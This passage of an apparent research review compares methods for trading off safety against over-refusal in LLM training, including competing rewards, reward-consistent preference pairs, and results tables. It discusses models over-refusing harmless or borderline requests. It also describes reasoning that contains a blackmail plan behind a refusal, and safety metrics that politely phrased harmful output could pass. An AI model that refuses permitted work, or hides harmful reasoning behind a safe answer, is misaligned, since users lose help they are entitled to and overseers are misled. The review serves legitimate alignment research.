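Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, deliberately made rewards conflict. On harmful prompts, they rewarded the policy for harmful content in its reasoning and for safe content in its final answer. They theorize that a model that explores the dangerous reading of a request is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. They capped the reward for harmful reasoning at 0.3 and used a helpfulness reward on harmless prompts.

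How Kim and Kumar applied the two rewards made a large difference. Suppose one output earns 0.3 for harmful reasoning and 0.2 for a mostly unsafe answer, while another earns 0 for harmless reasoning and 1 for a safe answer. If the rewards are added, the totals are 0.5 and 1, so GRPO would reinforce every word of the second output, including the harmless reasoning that the developer wanted to discourage. Kim and Kumar instead calculated separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer, so training would reinforce the harmful reasoning from the first output and the safe answer from the second.

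Training with a single total reward went wrong in two ways. Once answers became safe, early in training, differences in the reasoning dominated the reward. The reasoning then grew increasingly harmful, even on harmless prompts, and answers to those prompts became less helpful. When Kim and Kumar excluded outputs whose answers were already fully safe, the reasoning became less harmful, which was contrary to the goal. Using separate advantages avoided both problems.

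They combined safety under attack and willingness to answer harmless requests into one figure. It was 0.930 with separate advantages, 0.910 with a single total and 0.892 when they rewarded only safe answers. The figure is a quadratic mean:

combined score = √( (safety² + compliance²) / 2 )

This formula scores uneven results higher than even ones with the same average. A policy with scores of 1.0 and 0.8 gets 0.906, while a policy with 0.9 on both gets 0.9. A policy that refuses everything gets 0.71. The paper shows the separate rates only on a chart, and the combined figures do not show how much of the improvement came from less over-refusal.

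The policy also recovered better when the researchers forced it to continue from harmful reasoning. On one set of harmful prompts, its answers had an average safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.869 for the policy rewarded only for safe answers. The same moderation system produced these scores and the training reward. All of these safety measures cover only the final answer. In one of the paper's examples, the reasoning contains a blackmail plan even though the final answer is a refusal, so a product that displays the reasoning would expose the plan.

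### Training on pairs where both rewards agree

In *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026) change the training data instead of choosing between the safety and helpfulness scores. They call a preference pair reward-consistent if the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one on every objective. In HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, 60% of pairs are not reward-consistent for helpfulness and harmlessness.

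In one example, the question is whether siblings should be allowed to marry. An explanation of the genetic and legal problems scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness. A vaguer answer scores 0.5 and 0.8, and a bare "no" scores 0.4 and 1.0. The explanation scores higher than the vaguer answer on both objectives, so that pair is consistent. Pairing either of them with the bare "no" creates a conflict, because the "no" scores lower for helpfulness but higher for harmlessness.

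Their theorem concerns a version of DPO that includes a second reward model, r₂:

loss = −log σ(z)

z = (β / w₁) · D − (w₂ / w₁) · ( r₂(chosen) − r₂(rejected) )

Here D is the bracketed term in the DPO formula, which measures how far training has moved the policy towards the chosen answer, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two objectives. Training does not change r₂, so the second objective affects only the size of the update, through the factor σ(−z), and not its direction. With equal weights and D = 0, that factor is 0.73 if the chosen answer leads by one point on the second objective, 0.50 if the answers tie and 0.27 if it trails by one point. The theorem states that the second objective does not weaken the update if and only if the pair is consistent.

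The theorem is weaker than the paper's claim that consistent pairs ensure improvement on every objective. It applies to one pair at a time and relies on the reward models' scores. It does not cover how updates from different pairs interact or how the policy behaves on new prompts. Most of the experiments also use ordinary DPO, which has no r₂ term to shrink the update from a conflicting pair. Filtering out such pairs therefore still makes sense, but the theorem does not directly predict the results.

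In the main test, Xu and colleagues trained a Llama 3 policy first for harmlessness and then on helpfulness data. They measured how often the policy replied safely to the harmful requests in AdvBench, and used GPT-4o to compare its helpfulness with that of the model before any preference training.

| Data in the second stage | Safe replies | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
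| All original pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Conflicting pairs only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent pairs only | 91.0% | 43.4% |
| New consistent pairs | 84.4% | 71.1% |

Filtering the original data preserved safety but lost most of the gain in helpfulness, perhaps because it left fewer pairs. The last row shows the result of sampling eight new answers to each prompt and choosing the consistent pair with the largest helpfulness margin. This recovered nearly all of the helpfulness but lowered safety by six points. Sampling for 10,000 prompts took 15 minutes, and training took 40.

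Adding back 10% of the conflicting pairs did little harm. Safe replies fell to 82.1%, and the win rate rose to 73.0%. Adding back 20% lowered safe replies to 75.0%.

The method helps little with borderline requests. In the locked-car example, full instructions are the most helpful answer, the refusal is the safest, and the locksmith advice falls between them on both measures. The two rewards rank every pair of these answers in opposite orders, so the policy would learn nothing about whether to refuse. It could still learn from a pair such as a polite refusal and a rude one, but that would improve its refusals without teaching it when to refuse.

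### How the approaches compare

The experiments used different models, prompts and definitions of safety, so the table is more useful for finding gaps than for ranking methods.

| Approach | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (Li and colleagues) | Safety score up by 0.18 to 0.28 | No test on harmless prompts | Not measured |
| Gate (*Llama 2*) | Safety score rose with more safety data | Rare on ordinary prompts, much higher on borderline ones | Not measured for the gate |
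| Added rules (Mu and colleagues) | Unsafe answers down from 6.4% to 2.7% | Up from 1.9% to 3.0% | GPQA almost unchanged |
| Reward chosen by prompt type (Kim and colleagues) | Fell as the share of harmful prompts rose | Rose with that share | Shorter reasoning with more harmful prompts |
| Competing rewards (Kim and Kumar) | Reported with over-refusal as one score, up from 0.892 to 0.930 | See previous column | Best average of three versions on five tests, including maths |
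| Consistent pairs (Xu and colleagues) | Unsafe replies down from 43.9% to 3.7% when training for both goals at once | Not measured | Not measured |

A few experiments compared two approaches under similar conditions. In one, Mu and colleagues removed the helpfulness score from safety-related prompts and kept only the rules, which is similar to how Meta treats tagged prompts, and over-refusals rose slightly. A helpfulness score on those prompts therefore seems to reduce needless refusals a little.

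Kim and colleagues replaced the moderation score with GRM, so that one reward model scored every prompt. The resulting policies had nearly the same trade-off between safety and refusal but covered a narrower range of it. Choosing the reward by prompt type gave the developer a wider range of policies, including safer ones, but improved the trade-off little or not at all.

Xu and colleagues trained one policy with GRPO on an equally weighted average of the two rewards and another with DPO on consistent pairs. The DPO policy gave more safe replies (96.3% against 90.2%) and scored higher on helpfulness (77.0% against 74.0%), but the different training algorithms may explain some of the difference. For a closer comparison, they trained another policy with DPO on pairs selected by the average score alone, which reached 94.0% on safety and 70.1% on helpfulness. Most of the gain in safety over the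 original data therefore came from sampling new answers and scoring them for both goals, while the consistency rule mainly improved helpfulness.

These safe-reply rates, like the earlier HarmBench results, do not measure over-refusal. The helpfulness test would detect a policy that refuses ordinary requests, but not one that refuses only borderline ones.

Some safety scores are also so close to their maximum before training that they have little room to improve. In one experiment, *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) trained a policy on equally weighted rewards for harmlessness, length and conciseness. The harmlessness score came from a classifier that detects toxic language, and it was already 0.999 before training. Politely worded instructions for building a bomb could also score well, so the score could not show whether training had made the policy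 more willing to provide them.
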